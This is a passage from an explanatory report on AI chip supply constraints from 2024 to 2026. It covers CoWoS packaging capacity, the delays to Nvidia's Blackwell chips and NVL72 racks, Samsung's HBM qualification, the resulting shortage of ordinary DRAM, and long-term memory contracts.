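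In October 2025, TSMC's managers called capacity for both AI wafers and packaging very tight, according to VectorShift. In July 2026, Wei called packaging a limit on his customers' growth and said the gap between demand and capacity had widened. The phrase "extremely tight" in the headline of Wang (2026), *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, does not appear in TSMC's English transcript. Packaging was still in short supply in September, according to Chen (2026), *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*.

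Much of the disagreement comes from differences in dates and definitions. Epoch AI's estimates end in December 2025, so they cannot show whether packaging tightened again in 2026. They also measure who received the packaging, which is only indirect evidence of how much customers wanted. If Nvidia cannot get enough memory, it has less use for extra packaging that quarter, and its share of CoWoS may fall even though it would take more of both. Packaging can therefore remain scarce even when memory is the binding constraint.

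Wei was talking to investors, so he also had reason to emphasise demand. His customers probably exaggerate too. In the same call he said he believed every customer told him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth", because ambitious chief executives all plan to win. As with the double ordering of 2021, the real shortage is probably smaller than it looks from the orders.

Other evidence supports him, though. *IC design firms race to secure packaging capacity* (Liu, 2026) reports that chip designers in Taiwan, Europe and the United States called the packaging and testing shortage worse than expected, and they have little to gain from saying so. TSMC has been building new plants around the clock. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reported in October 2026 that the company is also considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20%, although TSMC has not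 confirmed this. Overall, the evidence suggests that packaging eased for part of 2025, mostly in comparison with memory, and was clearly short again by mid-2026.

### Outside packagers and Intel

Specialist packaging companies, such as America's Amkor and Taiwan's SPIL (part of the ASE group), are the most obvious source of extra capacity because they already package ordinary chips in huge numbers. The last stage of CoWoS, mounting the finished assembly on its substrate, is easier to hand over to them than placing dies on the interposer because it is closest to their usual work. In 2023 Intel, Samsung and ASE all had methods that could do a similar job to CoWoS, but only CoWoS was used in high volume for AI accelerators.

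Since then, Amkor and UMC, a Taiwanese foundry that makes older kinds of chip, have been receiving orders that TSMC cannot handle, AsiaAI.FYI reports. But their capacity is filling up too. *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen, 2026) reports that packaging firms were raising prices by July 2026. These firms can take over some steps from TSMC, but they also have to buy machines, and all buyers face long delivery times.

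Intel's EMIB method replaces the large interposer with small silicon bridges, embedded in the substrate only where two dies need dense wiring between them. This uses much less silicon and avoids making one very large, fragile sheet. Intel is promoting a newer version, EMIB-T, for custom chips from customers such as Google and Amazon. TSMC has a similar method, CoWoS-L, which places the bridges inside an organic wiring layer.

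Wei has welcomed the competition. Most of TSMC's business is making wafers, and a customer that has Intel package its chips can buy more wafers from TSMC. His encouragement is some evidence that TSMC is losing sales to the shortage. It is weaker evidence that EMIB-T will work at scale. Wei said in July that the technology looked good "according to the newspaper", and when an analyst asked in October whether TSMC would step in if a competitor failed to deliver, he did not answer directly. A customer that chooses EMIB-T has to design its package for it, so Intel is more useful for future accelerators than for those already in production.

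TSMC is working on its own replacement, CoPoS, which builds packages on rectangular panels instead of round wafers. Large packages fit a rectangle with less waste, and this advantage grows with package size. In July 2026 Wei said TSMC's new production line for cheaper packaging needed about another year to mature, so for most of 2027 additional supply will have to come mainly from more CoWoS lines.

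## Nvidia's Blackwell: a redesign and a difficult server rack

Nvidia announced Blackwell, the generation after the H100, in March 2024, when the queue for the H100 was already getting short. A design flaw lowered the yield of the first chips and, by outside accounts, delayed production by three months or more. The server racks that hold most Blackwell GPUs then proved hard to build, and manufacturers did not ship them in large numbers until the spring of 2025. The computing power Nvidia sold still rose every quarter, at first because it sold more of its older chips.

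### Timeline

Nvidia's financial quarters end in late January, April, July and October.

- **March 2024:** Nvidia announced Blackwell and a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, the GB200 NVL72.
- **May 2024:** Chief executive Jensen Huang told investors that Blackwell would start shipping in the quarter to July, according to Quartz.
- **2–4 August 2024:** The Information reported a delay of three months or more, and the research firm SemiAnalysis published a similar account two days later, as CRN's *Nvidia Delays Next-Gen Blackwell GPUs Due To Design Issues* recounts.
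- **28 August 2024:** Nvidia said it had shipped samples and changed a mask to improve yield. In Nvidia's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2024), finance chief Colette Kress forecast several billion dollars of Blackwell revenue in the quarter to January 2025, when production was to ramp up.
- **20 November 2024:** Kress said Blackwell was in "full production" and that Nvidia had shipped 13,000 samples in the quarter to October, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024).
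- **November 2024:** Dell shipped its first 72-GPU racks.
- **January 2025:** Nvidia closed a quarter with $11 billion of Blackwell revenue.
- **April 2025:** Manufacturers shipped about 1,500 of the racks in one month, more than in the previous three months together.
- **October 2025:** Huang put total shipments at three million Blackwell GPUs, excluding China.

### Two dies in one package

The H100's logic die was already close to the reticle limit, so for Blackwell Nvidia put two dies in one package. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025), a teardown of the main Blackwell chip, found two dies of nearly the maximum size and eight stacks of memory. The dies exchange data at 10 terabytes a second, fast enough for software to treat them as one GPU.

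A package with that much silicon is close to the limit of the version of CoWoS used in the H100, which has a single silicon interposer. Blackwell was the first high-volume product to use CoWoS-L, which instead uses silicon bridges in an organic layer, according to *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 2024).

The trouble with mixing these materials is that they expand by different amounts when heated. Silicon grows by roughly 3 millionths of its length per degree, and organic packaging materials by something like 15 millionths. Suppose a package 50 millimetres wide cools by 200 degrees after soldering. Left to themselves, the organic parts would shrink more than the silicon by

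(15 − 3) × 10⁻⁶ × 50 mm × 200 = 0.12 mm

The layers are joined and cannot slide past each other, so the package bends, which can strain or break the solder bumps between the layers. The risk is greatest where a bridge joins the two logic dies, because the bumps there are very close together and the bridge must be positioned almost exactly.

Patel and colleagues reported rumours that Nvidia had to redesign the bridges, the top wiring layers of the logic die, and the bumps that connect the die to its package. Nvidia has confirmed much less. When an analyst asked in August 2024 whether the packaging had changed too, Huang answered that the new mask was finished and that Blackwell had needed no functional changes. In October he said, "We had a design flaw in Blackwell," according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Says Blackwell GPU Design Flaw Affecting Yields Is 100% Fixed*. He said the flaw left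 the chip working but made the yield low, and that it was "100% NVIDIA's fault". He dismissed reports of a quarrel with TSMC as "fake news".

Capacity Media's *Blackwell GPU flaw '100% Nvidia's fault,' says CEO Jensen Huang* says the flaw was in the processor die and that TSMC found it late in production. This is compatible with a packaging problem. If the die's top layers and bumps could not withstand the bending, many packages would fail even with working circuits, and Nvidia could fix the fault by changing the die.

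### Why a new mask costs months

A chip's wiring is built on top of its transistors, so the time needed to correct a design depends on how far down the change reaches. If the transistors have to change, the foundry must start again with blank wafers, and corrected accelerators arrive 23 to 32 weeks later. If only the top wiring is wrong, the foundry can hold back wafers that have not reached those layers and finish them with new masks. The first corrected chips could then be ready in 11 to 14 weeks: two weeks for the last layers, one to four for wafer testing and eight for packaging. Making the masks and checking the first batch would add to that.

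A delay of about three months and Nvidia's later sales both fit the second case better. Nvidia sold $11 billion of Blackwell products in the quarter to January 2025. An accelerator sold in mid-December would normally have started as a blank wafer between early May and early July, before the flaw was publicly reported. Nvidia probably finished some of the chips it sold from wafers already in production. It may also have corrected the design well before announcing the change, or sold chips of the original design that passed their tests.

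The low yield also cost Nvidia money. Its gross margin fell from 78.4% in the quarter ending in April 2024 to 75.1% in the quarter ending in July, according to Nvidia's filing of 28 August. Kress attributed the fall to a larger share of new products and to write-downs on low-yielding Blackwell material. On $30 billion of revenue, the full 3.3-point fall is worth about $1 billion.

Packaging capacity would have been short even if the design had been sound. Patel and colleagues wrote that Nvidia and TSMC were aiming for more than a million Blackwell chips a quarter, while TSMC was still equipping a new plant for CoWoS-L and converting older CoWoS lines to the same process. They expected the conversion to make output uneven. They also reported that Nvidia was planning a simpler chip, the B200A, with one logic die and four memory stacks, which the older lines or outside companies could package.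 Epoch AI does not list the B200A among the Blackwell variants that Nvidia went on to sell.

### The 72-GPU rack

H100s usually sit eight to a server, with fans to cool them. The GB200 NVL72 is a full rack that holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs on 18 trays, plus nine trays of switch chips. The switches connect the GPUs so closely that they can work as one, which helps with models too large for a single server. But manufacturers have to get the whole rack working, whereas they could ship H100 servers one at a time.

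Patel and colleagues estimate that the rack draws about 125 kilowatts, while most data centres allow 12 to 20 kilowatts per rack. The GPUs alone draw 86 kilowatts when each runs at its full 1,200 watts. Fans can cool a rack drawing about 40 kilowatts if the operator leaves some rows empty, so the NVL72 needs liquid cooling. Pumps push coolant through metal plates on the chips, and each tray connects to the rack's pipes through couplings that let a technician remove it without draining the system. Some of these couplings leaked. Patel and colleagues also mentioned overheating, faults in power delivery and difficult circuit boards, but in August 2024 they considered most of these problems minor compared with those in packaging.

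The rack looked like a bigger obstacle by November. Data Center Dynamics, citing The Information, reported that the GPUs overheated when 72 of them ran together and that Nvidia had asked suppliers to change the rack's design several times.

The wiring adds another source of faults. Each of the 72 GPUs has a link to each of the rack's 18 switch chips, which makes 1,296 links. Suppose, using an invented figure, that each link has a 99.9% chance of working after assembly and that faults are independent. The share of racks in which every link works is then

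0.999¹²⁹⁶ ≈ 27%

and technicians have to find and repair at least one fault in the other 73%. Many such faults appear only once the trays are connected, so manufacturers need to test complete racks, with enough power and coolant to run them at full load. Hardware also fails later. Patel and colleagues reported that Nvidia advises customers to keep at least one tray per rack in reserve, which takes 4 of the 72 GPUs, or 5.6%, out of regular use.

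Nvidia leaves most of this assembly to other companies. Huang said in August 2024 that it sells the rack in parts because customers have different power limits and cooling equipment, and because such a heavy rack is best assembled near its data centre. As a result, Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Dell and others each had to learn how to build it.

Suppliers changed the delivery date for the first NVL72 racks twice, from early November 2024 to January 2025 and then to the first week of December, according to Culpium's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December*. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s First Blackwell GB200 NVL72 Server Racks Shipped* reported that Dell was already shipping some in November. But the Taiwanese manufacturers said in May 2025 that their shipments had begun only at the end of the first quarter. By then they had dealt with the leaks and overheating, as well as software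 bugs and faulty connections between chips, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating*. Most likely, a few racks went out early, while regular production took several more months.

Nvidia was more cautious with the B300, an improved Blackwell with more memory. It had designed a new circuit board, called Cordelia, for the B300's rack. In April 2025 it told suppliers to keep the existing board because the new one was causing installation problems, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA suppliers solve AI rack issues*. Nvidia put off Cordelia until Rubin, the next generation. Reusing a board that manufacturers already knew probably helped the B300, which was outselling the B200 by the third quarter of 2025.

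### Chips sold and racks finished

Manufacturers shipped about 1,000 NVL72 racks, containing about 72,000 GPUs, in the first quarter of 2025, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 AI server shipments*. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 521,000 B200s in the same quarter, so only around 14% of them could have been in a finished NVL72.

Some of the rest went into ordinary eight-GPU servers. Others were presumably still on boards at the manufacturers because there weren't enough working racks. This group was probably large, since Epoch AI believes Nvidia sells most Blackwell GPUs for 72-GPU racks. Both figures are rough, and the rack count may leave out some manufacturers. But even with twice as many racks, nearly 75% of that quarter's B200s would not have been in one.

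Nvidia's revenue therefore ran ahead of the computing power its customers could use. Kress told investors that the company ships mostly to server makers and integrators, and it can book a sale long before anyone uses the GPU. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind these estimates, counts chips that are ready to install and warns that bringing them online can take longer. Microsoft had planned to have Blackwell GPUs ready for OpenAI by the first quarter of 2025, but that date was already in doubt when 3D InCites wrote about the delay.

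### How older chips filled the gap

Nvidia kept increasing sales of the H100 and the H200, which is the same chip with 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. It also sold the H20, a much weaker version for China, until the United States banned it in April 2025. The table gives Epoch AI's central estimates of units sold, in thousands.

| Quarter | H100 and H200 | H20 | B200 and B300 | Total in H100-equivalents |
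|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2024 | 649 | 224 | – | 682 |
| July–September 2024 | 791 | 274 | – | 832 |
| October–December 2024 | 681 | 325 | 201 | 1,238 |
| January–March 2025 | 329 | 362 | 521 | 1,699 |
| April–June 2025 | 228 | 153 | 651 | 1,897 |
| July–September 2025 | 127 | 17 | 888 | 2,373 |

The estimates for most chips could be off by 15 to 20% either way. Epoch AI also assumes that sales are even within each of Nvidia's financial quarters. Blackwell shipments were surely rising through their first quarter, so the estimate of 201,000 for late 2024 is probably too high. The total Blackwell count may be too low, since it comes to 2.54 million by October 2025, compared with Huang's figure of three million.

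In the summer of 2024, when the flaw became public, Nvidia sold 22% more H100s and H200s than in the previous quarter. It could do this because neither of Blackwell's problems affected these older chips, which used a different form of CoWoS and went into familiar air-cooled servers. Some of Nvidia's partners offered a liquid-cooled H200 system to buyers who could not get a B200, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia partners indirectly confirm Blackwell B200 GPU delay*.

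This worked only because the older chips were already in production. Most of the H100s and H200s sold that summer must have started as wafers early in the year or come from stored dies. If Nvidia had stopped ordering them when it announced Blackwell, it would have had little to sell in the autumn.

The older chips were also a better substitute than they appear from the headline specifications. Epoch AI counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100s, but a B200 contains two logic dies of roughly the H100's size, made on a similar process, so its advantage per die is only about 26%. When Nvidia used a logic wafer for H100s instead of B200s, it therefore got about a fifth less computing power from the wafer, at least on paper. The H100s also needed more memory, with five stacks per die instead of four. They were a poor substitute for some customers, because a B200 at full power does about 47% more calculation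 per watt, and only the new rack could join 72 GPUs for very large models.

### How much did the delay matter?

Nvidia maintains that little went wrong. It says the chip needed no functional changes, demand exceeded supply, and production began in the second half of 2024. Fortune (2024) agreed that the August schedule matched Nvidia's earlier plans, though at the late end of the range. Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia feeds Wall Street's craving for Blackwell numbers* reports that Kress said in November that Blackwell revenue was on track to beat the first forecast. Voronoi's *Nvidia Delivered Strong Q4 Earnings, But the Stock is Down* quotes her later description of the $11 billion as "the fastest product ramp in our company's history".

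The revenue figures show no dip in late 2024:

| Quarter ending | Data-centre revenue, $ billion | Of which Blackwell, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 26 | samples only |
| October 2024 | 31 | samples only |
| January 2025 | 36 | 11 |
| April 2025 | 39 | about 24 |
| July 2025 | 41 | about 28 |
| October 2025 | 51 | – |

The Blackwell figure for April 2025 is based on Nvidia's statement that Blackwell made up nearly 70% of its data-centre computing revenue, which excludes networking. The July figure adds the 17% growth reported in Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest AI GPU Systems Expected To Grow Shipments By 300%*. Total growth was slow that quarter largely because Nvidia lost sales of the H20, which had brought in $4.6 billion the quarter before.

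Unit sales also support Kress's claim about the ramp. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 722,000 Blackwell GPUs in the first two quarters. The H100 took six quarters to pass that number, although Nvidia was a much smaller company then and had far less packaging capacity.

Patel and colleagues wrote in August 2024 that the problems would reduce Blackwell volumes into the first half of 2025, and would affect volumes more than the date of the first shipment. Nvidia's fast ramp and better-than-forecast revenue are consistent with that prediction, because Nvidia made the forecast after it had found the flaw and never published how many chips it had originally planned to sell. The rack figures support the prediction. The first racks shipped roughly on time, but manufacturers needed about five more months to reach 1,500 a month.

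A rough calculation can put an upper limit on the supply lost to the flaw, assuming it delayed sales by one quarter. If all of Nvidia's sales from October 2024 onwards had come a quarter earlier, the company would have sold 4.8 million H100-equivalents between July 2024 and March 2025, 28% more than the 3.8 million in Epoch AI's estimates. The true loss from a one-quarter delay was probably well below that, because much of the growth depended on new packaging lines, which TSMC would not have finished any sooner if the chip design had been better. The calculation counts only chips sold, so it leaves out the time that hundreds of thousands of Blackwell GPUs may have spent waiting for racks in early 2025, when customers had paid for the new chips but were still running their models on the old ones.

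## High-bandwidth memory: slow qualification and a worldwide shortage

In 2025, while manufacturers were learning to build Blackwell racks, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) replaced packaging as the scarcest input for accelerators. Each new accelerator needed more of it. A B300 has 288 gigabytes, more than three times as much as the standard H100. Samsung had been the largest memory maker for decades, but Nvidia would not use its newest HBM until late 2025. By then ordinary memory was running short too, and the contract price of a standard memory chip rose more than fivefold in the following eleven months.

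### How HBM is made

HBM is a stack of DRAM chips, the working memory found in every computer and phone. The stack sits on a base die, which passes data between the memory and the accelerator. The main steps are as follows:

1. The memory maker produces DRAM dies with thousands of extra copper connections running down into the silicon.
2. It grinds the wafers thin until those connections come out at the back. In HBM3E, the generation used in Blackwell, twelve memory dies and a base die must fit into a height of about 0.72 millimetres, so each is thinner than a typical human hair.
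3. It joins the dies through tiny solder bumps. Samsung and Micron press each die into place with heat, through an insulating film. SK Hynix melts the solder and then fills the gaps with a liquid compound that helps carry heat away.
4. It tests the finished stack and ships it for packaging.

If each layer has a probability p of being sound, and a single bad layer ruins the stack, then a stack of n layers has a yield of

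Y = pⁿ

If each layer has a 99% yield, 92% of eight-layer stacks and 89% of twelve-layer stacks work. At 98% per layer, only 78% of twelve-layer stacks work, and at 95% only 54% do. A failed twelve-layer stack wastes up to eleven good dies. Manufacturers limit the damage by testing dies before stacking them and adding spare connections, but small faults still cause far greater losses in HBM than in ordinary memory.

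Micron has said that HBM3E needs about three times as many wafers as DDR5, the standard memory in new servers and PCs, to provide the same number of gigabytes. An HBM3E die has about twice the area of a DDR5 die of equal capacity, because its vertical connections and much wider interface need space. Lower yields can account for the rest. If HBM3E's yield is two-thirds of DDR5's, the ratio is 2 ÷ 0.67, or about 3.

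HBM and ordinary DRAM come from the same production lines (S&P Global, 2026), so making more of one means making less of the other. If a company moves 10% of its wafers from DDR5 to HBM, it loses 10% of its memory output and gets back 3.3% as HBM, so its total output falls by 6.7%.

### Samsung's long wait for Nvidia's approval

Each HBM stack has to work with a particular accelerator at full speed, within limits on heat and power, after packaging, so a designer cannot swap one company's HBM for another's as a PC maker might with ordinary memory. If a stack fails, the supplier may have to change the DRAM design and start new wafers. TrendForce has estimated that HBM takes more than two quarters to go from blank wafer to finished stack, so one failed design can delay the supplier by more than half a year.

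SK Hynix supplied nearly all the HBM3 for the H100. Samsung hoped to catch up with the next generation, and in February 2024 it announced a twelve-layer HBM3E stack holding 36 gigabytes. At Nvidia's conference the next month, Jensen Huang signed one on display "Jensen Approved", but Nvidia had not yet qualified it. In May, Reuters reported that Samsung's HBM3 and HBM3E had failed Nvidia's tests because of heat and power consumption. Samsung denied this and said testing was going smoothly. Huang also denied that Samsung had failed, but said the engineering work was not finished.

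Reuters reported in July 2024 that Nvidia had cleared Samsung's older HBM3 memory, but only for the H20, a weaker chip made for China. In October, Samsung acknowledged that its newer HBM3E was late for a major customer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2025 that Samsung had to "engineer a new design". Korean newspapers reported in September 2025 that the twelve-layer version of HBM3E had passed Nvidia's qualification tests, about 18 months after Samsung announced it and a year after SK Hynix began mass-producing its own. The next generation, HBM4, was only months away, so Samsung had missed most of the period in which Nvidia was buying HBM3E.

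Neither company has published the test results, so the exact fault is uncertain. The long delay and Huang's remark suggest a more fundamental problem than a poor batch. But Samsung's memory was good enough for some other buyers. AMD said in June 2025 that its MI350 accelerators used HBM3E from Samsung and Micron.

Samsung did much better with HBM4. It began volume shipments in February 2026, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, on the Korean site iNews24. TrendForce said in June that a problem aligning data signals had delayed SK Hynix's qualification and pushed its volume production into the third quarter. SK Hynix moved some of the capacity this left idle to ordinary DRAM. Wang (2026), in *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp*, reported that volume shipments to Nvidia began at the end of June.

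SK Hynix says its HBM4 yields are above plan and that it is shipping on the schedule agreed with customers, though that schedule may have been revised. The investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter of 2026 and SK Hynix $7.6 billion, which would put Samsung ahead for the first time in the AI boom. The estimate is based on regional export statistics, so the order could easily be wrong. In October, HardverFokusz.hu's *Rekordbevételt ért el a Samsung 2026 harmadik negyedévében* (2026) reported that Samsung plans to start volume production of HBM4E, the generation after HBM4, in the first half of 2027. The same site had already reported that the new memory had Nvidia's approval.

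### Three suppliers can amount to one or two

Economists often measure a market's concentration by adding the squares of the companies' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the HBM market at 4,174, equivalent to 2.4 equal companies (10,000 ÷ 4,174). The market has become slightly less concentrated since SK Hynix's peak. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Jie (2026), in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*. Those shares are equivalent to about 2.6 equal companies.

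The memory supply available for a particular accelerator can be smaller than the total that memory makers could supply, because each maker's memory must first qualify for that accelerator. Suppose three companies could supply 50, 30 and 20 units, but only the first and third have qualified. The accelerator's designer can get 70 units. If a production problem then halts the first company's supply, the designer can get only 20, even though the second company has 30 to sell. Nvidia was in roughly this position with HBM3E, for which it depended on SK Hynix and, to a lesser extent, Micron.

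Nvidia approved all three companies for HBM4 in June 2026, according to TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity*. Early estimates quoted there put SK Hynix's share of the supply for Nvidia's Rubin generation at 60% to 70% and Samsung's at 20% to 30%, leaving Micron with 20% at most. SK Hynix's delay may have changed that split.

After Nvidia had approved all three suppliers, SK Hynix's customers were still asking for more than twice what it could supply, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), an account of the company's October earnings call on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn. TechSoda's argument that a place on Nvidia's approved list now matters more than production capacity is therefore a good explanation of how suppliers divide Nvidia's orders, but not of why memory is scarce.

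### How packaging gave way to memory

Epoch AI found that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers (those made on 3- to 5-nanometre nodes). These companies could hope to get more logic wafers by outbidding phone makers, but there were few other customers to outbid for HBM and packaging.

The study starts from estimates of how many chips each company sold and adds stock that Nvidia and AMD had bought or made but not yet sold. It then calculates the wafers, packaging and memory needed to make those chips, allowing for units lost to faults. It estimates total wafer supply by dividing TSMC's revenue from each node by an estimated price per wafer, then scaling up to include other foundries. CoWoS supply comes from outside estimates of capacity, and HBM supply from Micron's estimates of the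 whole market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. The study therefore measures HBM in dollars and the other two inputs in wafers.

Companies publish few of these figures, so Epoch AI gives each uncertain input a low, a likely and a high value, draws from those ranges many times, and reports the median with a 90% interval. That interval would not capture some errors, such as a wrong assumption about Nvidia's inventory. The study also leaves out inventory held for Google and Amazon, so it probably undercounts their use slightly. TrendForce's estimates for HBM are similar, though. They give the four companies 95% of the market in 2025, including 68% for Nvidia, compared with Epoch AI's 69% for Nvidia.

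Epoch AI's later data explorer gives a share of 80% to 85% for packaging in the last three quarters of 2025. The share was 99% in the first quarter and about 87% over the whole year.

The remaining gap, between 87% and "over 90%", probably comes from timing. The first study allowed for the eight weeks between packaging and shipment by comparing 2025's chips with capacity from roughly November 2024 to October 2025, or 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. The explorer instead counts demand in the quarter when the chips were packaged, and compares it with calendar-year supply. Its figures imply a supply of about 644,000 wafers, of which the four companies used about 560,000, or 87%. Dividing the same 560,000 wafers by the middle of the first study's range gives 93%. The logic share varies between versions for a similar reason, from 10% to 12%.

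By contrast, the four companies' share of HBM rose from 64% in the last quarter of 2024 to about 85% in the next quarter and 97% by the end of 2025. The first increase was partly due to a drop in Chinese purchases. Chinese companies had rushed to buy HBM before American export controls took effect at the end of December 2024, and Samsung shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks that month. When those sales stopped, the four American companies' share rose by about a third, but the value of the HBM they used rose by only about 15%, from $4.9 billion to $5.6 billion. The later increase is better evidence of a shortage, because it came from memory-heavy chips such as the B300 while supply was growing.

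SK Hynix and Micron had sold all the HBM they could make in 2025, and Nvidia was buying memory ahead of need. This is stronger evidence of scarcity than the share of HBM used by AI accelerator makers. Even 97% does not prove a shortage, because almost all HBM goes into AI accelerators and their makers would use most of it in a glut too.

The four companies' spending on components also rose mostly because of memory. The figures below, in billions of dollars, are Epoch AI's central estimates.

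| Component | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 12.1 | 31.5 | 19.4 |
| CoWoS packaging | 4.0 | 8.3 | 4.3 |
| Logic | 3.1 | 7.0 | 3.9 |
| Other parts | 2.8 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| Total | 22.0 | 52.1 | 30.1 |

By the end of 2025, HBM made up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components. Nvidia alone spent an estimated $24.3 billion on it that year, nearly three times as much as in 2024.

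### The shortage spreads to ordinary memory

Memory makers responded by giving more of their production lines to HBM. In October 2025 SK Hynix said this shift was limiting the supply of ordinary memory, and that it had already sold nearly everything it could make in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025).

Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose 45% to 50% in the last quarter of 2025. TrendForce estimated a further rise of 90% to 95% for the next quarter (Evertiq, 2026). Together, those increases nearly tripled prices in six months. A 16-gigabit DDR5 chip that cost $8.70 in October 2025 cost $48 by September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The research firm Counterpoint found that DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% more than a year earlier, although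 the amount of memory shipped grew by only about 4% in the quarter.

HBM production only partly explains the shortage. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by running other software, also need many ordinary server processors, and those use ordinary DRAM. Counterpoint estimates that AI data centres now have two GPUs for every such processor, down from four (凤凰网, *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%*, 2026). American cloud companies kept ordering server memory even after negotiating multi-year contracts, 박 reported in December (*3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, 2026).

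Ordinary DRAM is now so expensive that HBM is no longer clearly the better business. In October 2026 Counterpoint put DRAM at about $2 per gigabit and said HBM4 was heading towards $4. If HBM takes three times as many wafers per gigabit, it has to sell for three times the price to match DRAM's revenue per wafer, and at twice the price it brings in a third less. Zafar's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* reports that TrendForce reached a similar conclusion for some kinds of DDR5 and expects memory makers to use this to demand higher HBM prices in 2027. At $4 per gigabit, the memory for a 288-gigabyte accelerator would cost about $9,200.

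Phone and PC makers have suffered most. Their shipments fell by about 20%, and Samsung's phone and network division lost money in a quarter when the company as a whole made a record profit. Weak phone and PC sales had helped turn a chip shortage into a memory glut in 2022, but in 2026 memory prices kept rising because AI companies were ready to buy whatever memory the device makers did not buy.

### Long contracts and slow factories

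*Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) reports that large buyers now sign memory contracts for three to five years. SK Hynix has such contracts with 14 customers, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. HardverFokusz.hu reports that Samsung has committed 60% to 70% of its capacity to ten customers and has sold all the HBM4 it can make in 2027. SK Hynix's contracts keep prices within an agreed range and require deposits, which should discourage a repeat of the double ordering of 2021.

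SK Hynix told investors in October 2026 that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029, though that includes orders still under negotiation.

Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that some customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The customers are probably trying to secure a share of the output, since SK Hynix has little need for the money. Its operating profit in the third quarter alone was 83.3 trillion won (about $62 billion), roughly twice the minimum it plans to spend on capacity in the whole year.

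New factories will not help much before 2028. SK Hynix opened its M15X plant in Cheongju, South Korea, in October 2025, after two years of construction, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix*. Nam (2026) reported in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* that the company expects the plant to reach full capacity at the end of 2026. Going from the start of construction to full output will therefore take more than three years, even though SK Hynix was hurrying. The company expects the first fab at its next big site, in Yongin, to start production in 2027. Counterpoint expects most of the industry's major new fabs to begin producing only in 2028.

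They may also add less memory than their size suggests. SK Hynix points out that HBM takes up a growing share of production and each new DRAM process adds less capacity per wafer than earlier ones did. Some customers are trying to stretch the supply by ordering stacks with fewer layers, so the same number of DRAM dies makes more stacks.

### How long could it last?

SK Hynix expects the shortage to continue through 2030. Samsung expects supply limits to get worse in 2027 and says they may last until 2028. Both companies profit when customers believe memory will stay scarce, but independent forecasters mostly agree with them about the next year. Counterpoint expects prices to stay high throughout 2027, and TrendForce expects price increases to speed up again in the first quarter.

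Prices are rising more slowly for now. TrendForce forecasts that contract prices for ordinary DRAM will rise 10% to 15% in the last quarter of 2026. About half of all purchases fall under long-term contracts with price caps, and phone and PC makers cannot afford much more, so the slowdown is not evidence that memory has become easier to get.

TrendForce expects total DRAM shipments to grow this quarter, but industry sources cited in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. A fall that large in total output seems very unlikely while M15X is still expanding, so the sources may mean the memory left for buyers without long-term contracts.

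The main argument that the shortage will ease sooner is that demand may weaken. Peter Shu, chairman of the memory-module maker Transcend, expects prices to level off, though not to fall much, but investors are more worried. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the company's shares had lost just over half their value since peaking in mid-2026, partly because of fears that AI spending would slow. The Bank of Korea estimates that spending cuts by American technology companies could reduce South Korea's exports by up to $100 billion compared with earlier forecasts.

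The shortage will probably last through 2027 unless AI companies buy less, because so few large fabs are due before 2028. However, the memory industry has badly misjudged demand before, most recently in 2022, and the contracts have not yet been through a downturn. SK Hynix is also preparing for weaker demand. It is building the shells of its new fabs early but will open the cleanrooms in stages and install machines only as demand requires, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*. If orders weaken in 2027, some of the capacity planned for 2028 may arrive late.

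## TSMC's new factories and the shortage of 3-nanometre wafers

TSMC, like the memory makers, has to commit to building a fab years before it knows how many chips its customers will want. Until 2025 this mattered little for AI, because accelerators needed only about 12% of the world's advanced logic wafers. In 2026 several of the leading accelerators moved to TSMC's 3-nanometre node, and the company could not make enough wafers for them. TSMC is now building faster than ever, but its first additional 3-nanometre fab will not reach volume production until the first half of 2027.

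### The first Arizona factory

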